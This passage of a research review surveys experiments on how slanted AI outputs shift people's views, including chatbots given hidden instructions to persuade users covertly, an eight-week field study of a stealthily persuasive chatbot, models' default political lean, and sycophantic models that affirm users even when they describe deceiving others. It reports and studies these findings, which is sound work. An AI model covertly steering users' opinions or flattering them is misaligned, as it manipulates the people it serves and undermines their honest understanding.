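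Where the summary appeared on the page mattered less than whether it appeared at all. Moving it from the middle to the top strengthened its effect on attitudes by d = 0.10 for benefits, which was not significant on its own, and by d = 0.17 for harms. The move made no clear difference to intentions or policy support. Xu and colleagues attribute the stronger effect on attitudes to anchoring, since people see the summary first when it is at the top. Another possible explanation is that more people read it there.

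The experiment doesn't include a balanced summary, so it can't separate the effect of the slant from the effect of having any summary at all, although a balanced text could hardly have moved opinions in opposite directions. Participants also looked at a page they had not asked for and could not click on, and they answered the questions straight afterwards. Someone who really wanted to know about raw milk might have opened a few of the results. If she stopped at the summary instead, the effect would be larger in real life than in the experiment.

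### Chatbots with hidden instructions

A chatbot's emphasis can change with every reply. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, talk to GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions made the model answer as a liberal for some participants and as a conservative for others, while a third group talked to a neutral version. This is stealth persuasion by the definitions used here, but most people used the chatbot as a reference work. About 81% of opening questions in the first task took the form "What is [the topic]?", and only about 6% of people asked for the model's opinion.

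That task used obscure issues so that few people would have firm views. Liberals usually support two of them (multifamily housing and the Lacey Act, a law against wildlife trafficking), and conservatives usually support the other two (acting alone in foreign policy, and covenant marriage, which makes divorce harder). Participants rated their opinion on a seven-point scale before and after the conversation. Among Democrats discussing a conservative cause, the odds of a larger shift to the right were about 2.7 times as high with the conservative model as with the neutral one. On the liberal causes, the conservative model roughly quadrupled those odds in both parties.

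The liberal model's effects were less consistent. It reduced support for conservative causes among both Democrats and Republicans, but it did not raise support for liberal causes more than the neutral model did. Fisher and colleagues explain that the neutral model had already moved both parties in the liberal direction, which left little room for further change. This complicates the comparison, because the neutral model was supposed to be the baseline. GPT-3.5 may have leaned left without any instruction, or people who learn what a wildlife-trafficking law does may tend to approve of it, in which case no slant is needed to explain the shift.

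In the second task, participants played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They showed the chatbot their plan, discussed its feedback and then revised the plan. Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal model cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. Nearly half of the participants asked for the model's opinion, so this task is closer to asking for advice than to looking something up.

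The conversations from the budget task also suggest how the slant worked. Fisher and colleagues had GPT-4 label the persuasion techniques in each conversation, such as repetition and appeals to authority. They found no significant difference between the partisan models and the neutral one, though the result was close to significance (p = 0.07) and a larger sample might have revealed a difference. The clearer difference was in which aspects of the subject the models emphasized. The conservative model's messages focused more on security, for instance, and the liberal model's more on fairness and the economy.

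Of the people who used a partisan model, 54% said afterwards that it was probably or definitely biased, a far larger share than in the co-writing experiments. People who noticed the bias seemed to shift as much as those who didn't, perhaps because they thought the model's points were good. This comparison is weak, because the groups were small and the researchers couldn't randomly assign people to notice the bias.

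*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment on ranked-choice voting, a system in which voters rank the candidates instead of picking one. Participants received AI search answers that favoured or opposed the system, in either a neutral or a highly flattering tone. The slant strongly affected attitudes, and flattery had a smaller effect of its own. People who already knew the system were less affected by both.

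A test page at Syracuse University, which seems to belong to this experiment or a very similar one, shows how to build such a chatbot. Before answering, the model searches a library of sources either for or against ranked-choice voting. A company could slant a chatbot in the same way without changing the model. The slant could also arise by accident if the chatbot's search tool mostly returned pages from one side.

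### Moral judgments

Slanted chatbot replies can shift moral judgments as well as views on an obscure voting system. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated a series of moral scenarios and then discussed eight of them with a chatbot. For four scenarios, the chatbot had hidden instructions to make their judgment stricter or more lenient. For the other four, it did not try to influence them. Judgments moved in the intended direction when the chatbot tried to influence them (d = 0.7 to 1.6) and did not change when it didn't. Participants were unaware of the chatbot's purpose and rated both versions as equally likeable and convincing. Their views on how severely to punish the behaviour stayed the same.

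These effects are much larger than the 0.25 that Xu and colleagues found, but they call for caution. Each person served as their own comparison, and such designs often produce a larger d because stable differences between people drop out of the calculation. The effects had also grown to between 1.0 and 2.1 when the researchers asked again two weeks later, which is surprising because opinion changes after a single conversation usually fade. People may have kept thinking about the scenarios and persuaded themselves further, but with only 53 participants, it would be unwise to rely much on this result until someone replicates it.

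The chatbot in that experiment gave reasons over several turns of conversation, whereas *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) tested a short piece of written advice. Participants read the advice and then judged whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. The advice came from either ChatGPT or a "moral advisor", and only some participants saw an argument for it. It influenced their judgments with or without the argument, although advice without an argument is not persuasion in Simon's sense. The effect of a recommendation alone looks more like that of a first answer, although advice can be worth listening to, unlike the number on the wheel of fortune.

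### Slants that nobody planted

The studies since the hotel summaries have all involved a deliberate slant or a recommendation that the researchers selected. *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) examined what happens without either. It first established that models had a political lean. In simulated votes between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, 16 of 18 models chose Biden in all 100 attempts. When asked about the drawbacks of a candidate's policies, the models declined to answer 36% of the time for Biden and 17% for Trump. They also wrote longer answers about the benefits of Biden's policies than about the benefits of Trump's.

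The team then had 695 registered voters discuss the candidates' policies with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4 for five exchanges. Nobody told the models to persuade. Before and after the conversation, the voters split 100% between the two candidates to show how they leaned. The average share for Biden rose from 50.8% to 52.4%. Another 240 people wrote down their thoughts on similar questions without an AI. Relative to this group, talking with an AI raised Biden's share by 1.5 to 2.3 points, depending on the model.

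Potter and colleagues also report that Biden's lead among the participants grew from 0.7% to 4.6%, which sounds more dramatic. They counted anyone who leaned even slightly towards a candidate as a voter for that candidate, so an undecided person who moved from 50% to 51% became a new vote for Biden. About a quarter of the undecided participants did shift towards him. The earlier, smaller figure better describes how far people moved.

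It isn't clear that the models' lean caused the shift. Llama's replies favoured Biden the most and GPT-4's the least, yet the estimated effect was smallest for Llama and largest for GPT-4. These estimates are too close together to rank the models with any confidence. More favourable replies went with bigger shifts among undecided voters but not among Trump supporters, some of whom complained about the obvious bias and ended up liking Biden less. One Trump supporter who softened said the AI had made valid points and wasn't biased. Potter and colleagues say they can't identify which feature of the conversations moved people.

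Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, separated a model's default lean from its instructions more carefully. They asked 1,523 Americans to support or oppose four proposals, on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Before each decision, participants either discussed the proposal with a model for three minutes or had no conversation. For each topic, the researchers chose models whose answers to survey questions and other political tests were unusually liberal or conservative. They told the model to argue for its side in some conversations, and in others only to stay on topic and behave naturally.

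Models that behaved naturally had no measurable influence. The estimate was −0.2 percentage points, and the margin of error excluded even the smallest effect the team had defined in advance as meaningful. When instructed to argue, the same models moved people 10.6 points further towards their side. The paper's average effect of 3.5 points for all conversations combines these two results, so it doesn't describe either.

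The null result is the strongest evidence against the idea that default leanings sway users, but many participants probably had a fairly even-handed conversation, so we can infer little about how they would have reacted to a slanted one. The researchers selected the models by how they answered when told to pretend to be an American voter, among other roles. A model that gives liberal answers in that role may still present both sides when a user asks about a tax proposal. Aldahoul and colleagues found some evidence of this when they put political questions from 1,019 real ChatGPT conversations to five newer models and had three other models judge the replies. For the 883 questions on which all three judges gave valid ratings, between 64% and 80% of each model's replies were rated neutral, although all five models leaned liberal on balance.

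This may partly explain why the two experiments disagree. Potter's team used older models in conversations about two famous politicians, on whom the models had an obvious lean. The team also measured preferences on a 100-point scale, which can register a small shift that a choice between "support" and "oppose" would miss. Both results are compatible with a default effect of a couple of points when a model has a marked lean and no detectable effect when it doesn't.

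Both teams found that the lean mostly arises, or at least grows, in the later stages of training, when developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. In the three model families that Aldahoul and colleagues compared, this step moved survey answers from near the political centre to about where strong Democrats stand. Miyazaki and Hall, however, found no uniform bias to the left when they studied AI voting advice in Japan, and three of the five models recommended the conservative Liberal Democratic Party by default. Letting the models search posts on X shifted their advice modestly leftwards. As in the ranked-choice experiment, the sources a chatbot uses may matter as much as the model.

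### Agreement with the user

Besides any political lean, models tend by default to side with whoever is asking, which researchers call sycophancy. Cheng (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when the user mentioned deceiving or manipulating somebody. When ChatGPT draws on earlier conversations, its answers lean slightly towards the user's own party, which may be a mild political form of sycophancy.

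This kind of slant should be particularly hard to notice because it sounds sensible to the person it flatters. In experiments described in PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. Participants tended to regard the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, so asking users is a poor way to find out whether an assistant is fair.

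In contrast to evidence of polarisation, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) report in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that AI advice had depolarising effects, which were stronger among people who use AI often. Participants also did not prefer more sycophantic advice. An assistant would increase polarisation by agreeing with everybody and reduce it by giving everybody roughly the same answer. Which effect is larger presumably depends on the model and the question.

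Users can also introduce a slant by how they phrase a question. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, ran 21 studies on conventional and AI-assisted search. People's existing beliefs influenced their search terms, and the search tools returned narrow results that matched those terms, so people changed their minds less than they might have. Someone who asks about the dangers of raw milk will get an answer about its dangers. Even if the answer is accurate, it may leave her with the same one-sided picture that Xu and colleagues created deliberately.

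But people also learn from these systems. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) estimates that in the week before the 2024 election, 13% of eligible British voters used a chatbot to look for information relevant to their choice. In randomised trials with 2,858 people, conversations with AI raised political knowledge about as much as searching the web did, across different issues, models and prompts. Some of the voters who changed their minds after talking to a chatbot may have done so because they learned something true.

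## Whether following an AI suggestion is bias or a sound use of information

People who learn something true from a chatbot should change their minds. So should people who see only its answer, without reasons, if the chatbot is usually right. Collins bases his critique on this point. An AI's answer is usually informative, unlike the number on the wheel of fortune, so researchers can't call following it "anchoring bias" until they have worked out how far a sensible person would have followed it.

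### A model that seemed 85% accurate

Collins's main example comes from Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), who report two experiments in *Deciding Fast and Slow*. In the first, 47 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk predicted whether students would pass or fail a class, using facts such as absences, past failures and the parents' education. A simple statistical model also made predictions. In 15 practice rounds, participants answered, then saw the correct answer and the model's prediction. The researchers told them that the model was 85% accurate and had picked the practice students so that it would be. In the 36 test rounds, the model's prediction appeared next to the student's details and was right only 58.3% of the time, partly because the researchers had reversed eight correct predictions.

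Rastogi and colleagues measured anchoring bias by how often people agreed with the model. On the reversed predictions, people disagreed 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds to answer and 67% when they had 25. The researchers conclude that extra time helps people adjust away from the anchor.

Collins is reluctant to call people biased for acting on information that was designed to deceive them. Their own experience also supported the 85% figure, since a model with a true accuracy of 60% would get 13 or more of 15 practice students right only about 3% of the time.

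A simple case shows how much the stated accuracy matters. Suppose a person is 60% sure that the answer is A, and an AI's answer is B. In 100 such cases, B is the right answer in 40, and an AI that is 85% accurate picks B in 34 of those. A is the right answer in the other 60, and the AI wrongly picks B in 9 of them. So when the AI picks B, the chance that B is right is

34 / (34 + 9) ≈ 79%

and the person should switch. If the AI is only 60% accurate, it picks B correctly in 24 cases and wrongly in another 24, so the chance is 50% and she should be undecided. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, and it assumes here that the person and the AI make their mistakes independently. Under that assumption, she should follow the AI whenever its accuracy is higher than her confidence in her own answer.

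Rastogi and colleagues define anchoring bias in a way that would allow for this. In their model, a person multiplies the odds from her own evidence by the odds from the AI's answer, raised to a power β:

odds of B = (her own odds of B) × (odds that the AI is right)^β

If β is 1, she gives the AI the weight it deserves, and if β is above 1, she is anchored. In the example, her own odds of B are 40/60 and the odds that the AI is right are 85/15. With a β of 1, multiplying them gives odds of about 3.8 to 1, or a 79% probability of B. Somebody who believed that the AI was only 60% accurate would need a β of about 4.3 to be equally convinced. The first person reasons correctly from a false claim and the second is badly biased, yet both would agree with the AI equally often. The experiments measured only agreement, so their results can't distinguish between these two cases.

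In the second experiment, 479 people did the same task with a weaker model, which lacked three useful facts that the participants could see. The researchers again presented it as 85% accurate, but it was right 60% of the time. People working alone got 61.9% right, and the four groups with the model got between 61% and 61.9%. But on rounds where the model was wrong and had low confidence, people working alone were right 61.8% of the time, compared with 36% to 38% in three of the groups that saw its prediction. Rastogi and colleagues take this as evidence that anchoring does harm.

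Collins replies that on rounds selected because the model was wrong, any use of its advice will look harmful. Someone who always followed a model that really was 85% accurate would score zero on those rounds and 85% overall. The advice also helped people on the rounds where the model was right. Groups that followed less of the wrong advice also tended to follow less of the right advice, which is why their overall scores were so similar.

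One group also saw whether the model's confidence was high or low. When the model was wrong and its confidence was low, this group got 43.8% right, compared with 37.5% for a group that had the same amount of time but no confidence label. People apparently gave the advice less weight when they knew the model's confidence was low, as they should.

Collins shows that these experiments don't establish a bias, but doesn't rule one out. Participants might still have given the model's prediction more weight than the 85% figure they had heard justified. To find out, researchers would need to measure how confident each person was before seeing the prediction, then compare the change in confidence with the change Bayes' rule would give.

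### Following too little

Collins goes further and argues that the usual problem is "insufficient anchoring". He cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which pooled 370 results from 106 studies. It found that teams of a person and an AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone, except on creative tasks.

That result can come from trusting the AI too little or too much. If the AI is better than the person, the team falls short because people reject its good advice more often than they catch its errors. If the person is better, the team falls short because they follow the AI when they should not. Collins says that the AI is better in most statistical tasks, so in those cases the shortfall does mean that people trust it too little. He also reanalysed data from a 2018 study by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people could alter a model's forecasts, and found that the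 changes made no difference on average in one group and made the forecasts worse in another.

Two newer experiments support him. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode correct AI advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so they would have been right about 11 percentage points more often if they had never overridden it. More detailed advice and explanations made people follow the AI more but did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with AI help. They missed 3.9% of the opportunities to be helped, and switched to a wrong answer in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right at first.

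But teams in the second experiment made more mistakes when sources agreed on a wrong answer. When one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, the share of missed opportunities rose to 64.5%. When the AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned correct first guesses more than 10% of the time. Agreement between independent sources is good evidence, so neither reaction is foolish in itself. Relying on agreement becomes a mistake if the sources tend to make the same errors, and users can rarely check whether they do.

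Following an AI can be reasonable even for someone who knows that her own judgment is better. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) sets out a model in which solving a problem takes effort. If a correct answer earns a dollar and thinking would raise the chance of getting it from 70% to 75%, the thinking is worth five cents. Someone who would rather give up five cents than make the effort should accept the AI's answer. The paper classes this as overreliance, and a judge who saves effort this way is more likely to decide a defendant's case wrongly. Collins's defence covers only good use of the available information, so it doesn't apply here, even if following the AI is a good use of the person's time.

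### AI advice that reduces biases

If people follow AI advice because it is informative, good advice should improve their judgments. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), from the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), tested this by giving 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States problems known to produce biases. Some had no help, while others had to send at least one message to a chatbot built on Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 before answering.

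In one problem, people imagined that they had booked a hotel room for a club meeting and were then offered a better room for free. Without the chatbot, they were 29 percentage points more likely to stick with the hotel if they had already paid the full price than if they had paid a small deposit, compared with 16 points with the chatbot. In another problem, a taxi driver had taken the more reliable of two routes to the airport and either arrived on time or got stuck. Getting stuck made people 32 points more likely to choose the less reliable route next time, but only 10 points more likely if they had consulted the chatbot.

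BIT also ran a version of the wheel of fortune experiment. It asked some people whether more or fewer than 100 babies are born each day in the US, asked others the same question with 50,000, and told them that the number they saw was random. Without AI, the median estimate was about 24,000 higher for people who saw the larger number, but the difference was only about 2,000 for people with the chatbot. The right answer is roughly 9,900, which a chatbot can supply. People with the chatbot may therefore have been just as willing to follow a number they were given, but had a more accurate one available.

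The chatbot did not always help. In a problem about magazine subscriptions, BIT added a "decoy", a print-only subscription that cost as much as print and online together. The decoy reduced the share of people choosing the cheap online-only option by about 10 percentage points without the chatbot and by about 30 with it. The chatbot could warn people off the expensive option when there was no decoy, but when there was one, it could identify the trick and still recommend the combined subscription that the decoy was meant to promote. People who follow a generally good adviser will also make errors like this one when its advice is bad.

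Another version of the chatbot asked questions to make people reflect instead of giving answers. It did not significantly reduce the hotel, taxi or birth-number effects, so the benefit probably came from the answers. When BIT took the chatbot away and posed new problems about sunk costs and decoys, the groups did not differ significantly, which suggests that people had used the advice without learning the general lesson.

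These results are less secure than the large sample suggests. Only 70% of participants who had to consult the chatbot finished, compared with 94% of those without it, and the people who dropped out differed from those who stayed. BIT calculated that under worst-case assumptions, some of the effects could shrink substantially or reverse.

### Seeing the AI's verdict before or after one's own

Under Bayes' rule, the order in which people receive evidence should not affect their conclusions. If they reach different conclusions depending on whether the AI's answer comes first, they must be doing something other than weighing information. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 150 people in Spain, who judged three criminal cases from witness statements. One group saw an AI's verdict, confirmed or changed it, and then gave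 their own judgment. The other group judged each case before seeing the AI's verdict. The AI's verdict matched the witness statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

In the third case, 66.2% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's verdict were correct, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen it. But in the first two cases, where the AI was right, 63.2% of the people who had already seen its verdicts got both right, compared with 35.1% of those who judged first.

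Agudo and colleagues suggest that the wrong verdict acted as an anchor. But these figures compare people who had received the AI's verdict with people who had not yet received it, and useful evidence should produce the same pattern. Participants could rate guilt as high, medium or low, and "medium" counted as inaccurate. Only 25 of the 150 adopted the AI's wrong verdict. Many of the others presumably chose "medium" because the AI's verdict contradicted the witnesses, which is a reasonable response.

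The second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, used a scale from 0 to 100, so we can compare the shifts with those Bayes' rule prescribes. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who had not seen the AI's verdict rated guilt at 18 on average, and those who had seen it rated guilt at 28. When the witnesses pointed to guilt and the AI to innocence, the averages were 80 and 71. Each difference is about half a standard deviation. The AI was right in two cases out of three. Someone who starts at 18% and hears a verdict of guilt from a source with that accuracy should move to about 31%, and someone who starts at 80% and hears the opposite should drop to about 66%. The actual shifts were slightly smaller. The comparison is rough, because ratings aren't quite probabilities and nobody told the participants how accurate the AI was, but it gives no sign that people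 gave the AI's verdict too much weight.

People who saw the AI's verdicts seem to have gained too little from them when the AI was right. Its correct verdicts should have moved the ratings from about 19 to 10 and from 78 to 88. The actual averages were 17 and 81, not significantly different from the other group's. Perhaps people avoided the ends of the scale. In any case, the AI's errors harmed their judgments more than its correct verdicts helped.

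Giving their own judgment first did not protect people once they saw the AI's wrong verdict. The right way to measure the effect of order is to compare the groups after both had seen everything. At that point, 29.5% of those who saw the AI's verdict first and 31.3% of those who judged first were right in all three cases where the AI erred. In the smaller experiment, the figures were 34.2% and 43.2%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

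Agudo and colleagues describe other experiments that did find an effect of order. Green and Chen (2019) asked people to estimate the chance that defendants would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. The estimates were most accurate when people made their own, saw the algorithm's and then answered again, and less accurate when they saw the algorithm's first. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) asked people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish, and found that wrong AI advice misled people less if they had already given an answer.

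People had the same facts in either order, so the information in the advice doesn't fully explain this. A likely reason is that people who saw an answer first looked at the facts less carefully. That may be a reasonable way to save effort, even if it is a loss when judged only on accuracy.

Outside the laboratory, it is even harder to judge whether people rely too much on an AI. Agudo and colleagues modelled their task on RisCanvi, a system that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending in Catalonia. Officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it classes as high-risk go on to reoffend. These figures alone don't establish automation bias, meaning that people follow a machine's wrong recommendation when they could have known better. The 18% could still be far above the rate among other prisoners, and officials may mostly be agreeing with low-risk ratings.

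### Errors that outlast the AI

Participants in the next experiments had good reason to trust their own judgment. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) taught people a simple rule for diagnosing an invented disease from images of dark and light cells. For half of the participants, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones and negative otherwise. For the rest, the rule was reversed. Participants had to pass a practice test before going on. Some then classified samples with the help of a fictitious AI, which was right about five images in six but always wrong about those with 40% dark and 60% light cells.

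In the first experiment, 169 students classified ten of these 40/60 images. Those with the AI got 2.2 wrong on average, compared with 0.7 for those without it. In a second experiment, with 199 people, the AI was removed after 60 images. People misclassified 35% of the 40/60 images while they had the AI and 18% after it was removed, compared with 6% and 5% for people working alone. In a third experiment, with 197 people, the error rate fell only from 37% to 33% when the AI was switched off.

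A reasonable learner would have followed the AI less. People without its help classified about 94% of the 40/60 images correctly. Someone that reliable who disagrees with an AI that is right five times in six should still be about 76% sure of her own answer. Participants may have underestimated their own reliability, and the averages probably hide large differences between people who checked the images and people who nearly always took the AI's word. Even so, they knew the rule and could apply it. In the second experiment, 58% of those with the AI said they had noticed mistakes in its advice, as did about 81% of participants in the third.

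The test without the AI also included images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, for which the rule gave no answer. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI classified 2.9 of five such images in line with its earlier errors, compared with 2.2 for the others (d = 0.37). In the third, the figures were 3.7 and 2.7 (d = 0.61). Vicente and Matute see this as a sign that the bias had spread to new cases. But these answers are easier to defend than the errors on the 40/60 images, because someone with no other basis for an answer may sensibly use what a mostly accurate adviser said about similar cases.

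Vicente and Matute consider two explanations for the lasting errors. People may have needed time to start looking carefully again after leaving the work to the AI, or they may have learned a new rule from its answers. The results for the evenly split images and the small drop in errors in the third experiment both favour the second explanation. Practising alone first did not protect people in that experiment. Their errors on the 40/60 images rose from 7% to 37% when the AI was switched on.

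In contrast to these results, BIT found no carry-over, perhaps because its follow-up questions concerned new situations, such as a cinema ticket after a hotel booking. People would have had to recognise the same principle in a different story, whereas Vicente and Matute's participants went on classifying the same kind of image. People may pick up a habit from an AI more easily than a principle.

### Repeated contact with a biased AI

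In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot tracked this kind of learning as it happened. An earlier group had judged arrays of twelve faces and answered "more sad" 53% of the time, although exactly half of the arrays were more sad. A neural network trained on those answers exaggerated the tendency, choosing "more sad" 65% of the time. Fifty new participants then did 300 rounds with this network, giving their own answer each time before they saw the network's.

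Before interacting with the AI, participants called 49.9% of the arrays of faces "more sad". With the AI, the average rose to 56.3%, and it reached 61.4% in the last block of rounds. Participants answered before seeing the AI's judgment of the same faces, so they can't have been copying it. They had come to see the faces differently, and by the end they had adopted about three quarters of the AI's bias toward "more sad".

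Glickman and Sharot say that such learning may be "perfectly rational" if people think the AI is better than they are. Participants had no correct answers to check the AI against and were told only that it had been trained for the task. They could reasonably treat its answers as a guide to how sad a face has to look to count as sad. But the AI was hardly better than people, with an accuracy of 66%, compared with 63% for the human answers it learned from.

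The belief that an AI must be better had a large effect by itself. When participants knew they were seeing other people's answers, they switched on 11% of the rounds where they disagreed. When the researchers presented people's answers as an AI's, participants switched on 32%. As with the claim of 85% accuracy, they may have reasoned well from something false, but this time they had assumed the AI was more accurate without being told so.

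Repeated contact with an algorithm can also improve judgment. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. After working with an accurate algorithm, their own average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm that overstated the share by 25 points raised their estimates by about 2 points. Participants said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but relative to the usual spread of answers, both had influenced them equally. People often learn without noticing, so this doesn't make the learning unreasonable. But someone who doesn't know she has picked up a bias can't correct it when she later finds out the source was wrong.

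The result hardest to defend as learning involves images of people. Glickman and Sharot asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed White men. They then showed 100 participants six faces of different races and genders and asked who was most likely to be a financial manager. Participants chose the White man in 38.2% of cases after seeing the generated images for 1.5 seconds at a time, up from 32.4% before. A group that saw abstract patterns instead chose him in 27.3% of cases, down from 28.4%. Participants knew that an AI had made the images, so they had little reason to treat them as a sample of real financial managers. The images may have just made White men's faces come to mind more easily.

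Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with 782 people in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*. Participants looked at faces of young men and women and chose the character traits that fitted their first impression. They did this without help for 24 faces and with recommendations, supposedly from an AI, for another 24. The recommended traits matched gender stereotypes for some participants and contradicted them for others. On their own, people chose somewhat stereotypical traits. Recommendations that matched the stereotypes strengthened this tendency, and those that contradicted them reversed it.

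The recommendations were on the screen while people chose, so the experiments show compliance with advice rather than a lasting change from repeated contact. Participants believed that the AI had analysed each face, but the researchers had assigned the traits by gender. People who have only a photograph to go on, and think an AI can tell more from it than they can, have a reason to accept its suggestions. That belief may not have been sensible, though, because no one had told participants how accurate the AI was.

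Allan and colleagues also report that stereotypes spread more easily than challenges to them. In the second experiment, participants' choices showed 46% of the AI's slant when that slant matched the stereotype and 29% when it contradicted the stereotype. This could be confirmation bias, where people give extra weight to what they already believe, but it could also reflect where people started, because the percentages measure the slant of their final choices rather than how far they moved. Someone who starts with a slight stereotype will end up with a larger slant after a push in that direction than after an equal push the other way. If the initial stereotyping was about 8.5% as large as the AI's slant, equal movement in both directions would produce exactly the published figures. In the third experiment, where GPT-3.5 put the traits into short descriptions, the figures were closer, at 51%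 and 45%, and the difference was no longer significant.

### Opinions without a right answer

Researchers can tell whether someone relied too much on an AI only if they know the right answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a common definition of appropriate reliance, the ability to tell correct from incorrect AI advice and to act accordingly. Researchers can't check advice this way when the question is whether the death penalty is wrong or whether social media is good for society. An AI can't be 85% accurate about the death penalty in the sense the worked example requires, so Bayes' rule can't be used to calculate how far a person should change their view.

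Judgments can become more consistent without becoming better. BIT also asked people whether it was acceptable to divert a train so that it killed one person instead of five, and to push a man in front of a train to save five. Most people approve of the first and reject the second. The chatbot that asked reflective questions narrowed this gap by about 14 points, which BIT thinks happened because people noticed the similarity between the cases. Nearly all of the change came from greater approval of pushing the man, which rose from roughly 14% to 27%. Someone who thinks pushing is wrong won't see this as an improvement, and people could have become just as consistent by rejecting both actions.

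Parts of an opinion can still be right or wrong. Whether raw milk protects children from allergies is a factual question, and a person who learns the answer from an AI summary has reason to change her view of raw milk. But in the experiments with slanted summaries and writing assistants, the researchers assigned the slant at random. Even if the individual points were true, participants could learn no more about the issue from the slant's direction than people could learn about the United Nations from the wheel. A person who assumed the AI had selected the points fairly could respond sensibly to each one and still end up with an opinion decided by chance. So people can make sound use of what they know while an influence they haven't noticed changes their views.

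In the worked example, lowering the AI's accuracy from 85% to 60% reduced the chance of B from 79% to 50%. Likewise, if people had been treating a slanted writing assistant as a reliable source, warning them about the slant should have weakened its influence, but the warnings in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiment did not. Collins's view could still hold if people were responding to the assistant's arguments, whose quality doesn't depend on who supplies them. That defence doesn't cover ChatGPT's moral advice, which influenced people even without an argument. A recommendation alone could count as evidence only if people had reason to think that ChatGPT's moral judgment was better than their own.

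## How large the effect is in everyday use and how long it lasts

In nearly all the experiments so far, the researchers made sure that participants came across the slant by setting the essay question, putting the summary on the page or telling them what to discuss with the chatbot. Outside a study, people choose what to ask an AI, and most of their questions have nothing to do with topics like the death penalty or raw milk. Those who think the influence is very small in everyday use rely mainly on this difference, and their best evidence is Kalla's field experiment.

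### Eight weeks with a stealthy chatbot

Kalla randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group spent eight weeks with a custom-built chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without telling them it was doing so. Another group used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

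The chatbot's hidden arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations over two months, about a tenth of the 0.36 shift from one open conversation. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the smaller shift moves the average user from the 50th percentile of the control group to just above the 51st.

The design gave the chatbot a good chance of having an effect because it argued against whatever each person believed. A model that always leans one way can do little to shift users who already agree with it. Kalla also preregistered the experiment, so the small figure is unlikely to result from a convenient choice of analysis.

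The estimate is not very precise, even with so many participants. If the groups were about equal in size, the margin of error for a simple comparison between two of them would be roughly ±0.09 standard deviations, or perhaps ±0.05 if the analysis accounted for people's earlier attitudes. The true effect of the stealthy chatbot could therefore be zero or as high as 0.12. Even 0.12 would be only a third of the effect of the open conversation, so the open conversation clearly had the larger effect.

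Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force users into an openly persuasive conversation. The stealthy chatbot had to wait for users to mention the policy.

### How often the subject comes up

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes the general version of this argument. Most studies show people a message and measure how far they move, but the effect on a population also depends on how many people the message reaches. In the simplest case:

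average effect = (share of people exposed) × (average effect on those exposed)

Laboratory experiments set the first term to 1 and measure the second. Kalla's experiment measured the product.

Usage figures suggest that people may rarely discuss any particular policy with AI. According to *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), about 700 million people were using ChatGPT each week by July 2025, and they sent 18 billion messages a week. That is about 26 messages per person each week, or a little over 200 in eight weeks. AI companies' usage reports don't estimate how many of these messages are political. If one in a thousand concerned a particular economic policy, the average user would send 0.2 such messages in eight weeks, so at least four in five users would never raise the subject in that time.

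People who bring politics to a chatbot often want information or help with a document, as *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* notes. Asking for a summary of a tax bill gives the model some chance to influence the user's views, but much less than debating the bill does.

The formula also helps to explain how Kalla's field result and the earlier laboratory results could both be right. Slanted writing assistants moved survey answers by about 0.2 standard deviations. If one person in six had a single encounter of that strength over eight weeks and the others had none, the average shift would be about 0.034 standard deviations.

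An average of 0.034 could arise in other ways, though. If a stealthy argument works as well as an open one, about one participant in eleven would have needed to encounter it. In that case, a slanted chatbot strongly affects the few people who ask about the subject. If everybody encountered the argument, each person must have moved only a tenth as far as in an open conversation, so the chatbot hardly affects anyone. A company or regulator would have much more reason to worry about the first case.

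A hidden argument is probably weaker than an open one, because a chatbot can't fit nearly as many factual claims into an answer about something else. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and models were most persuasive when instructed to supply facts and evidence. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points on a 100-point scale. Under those instructions, a version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation.

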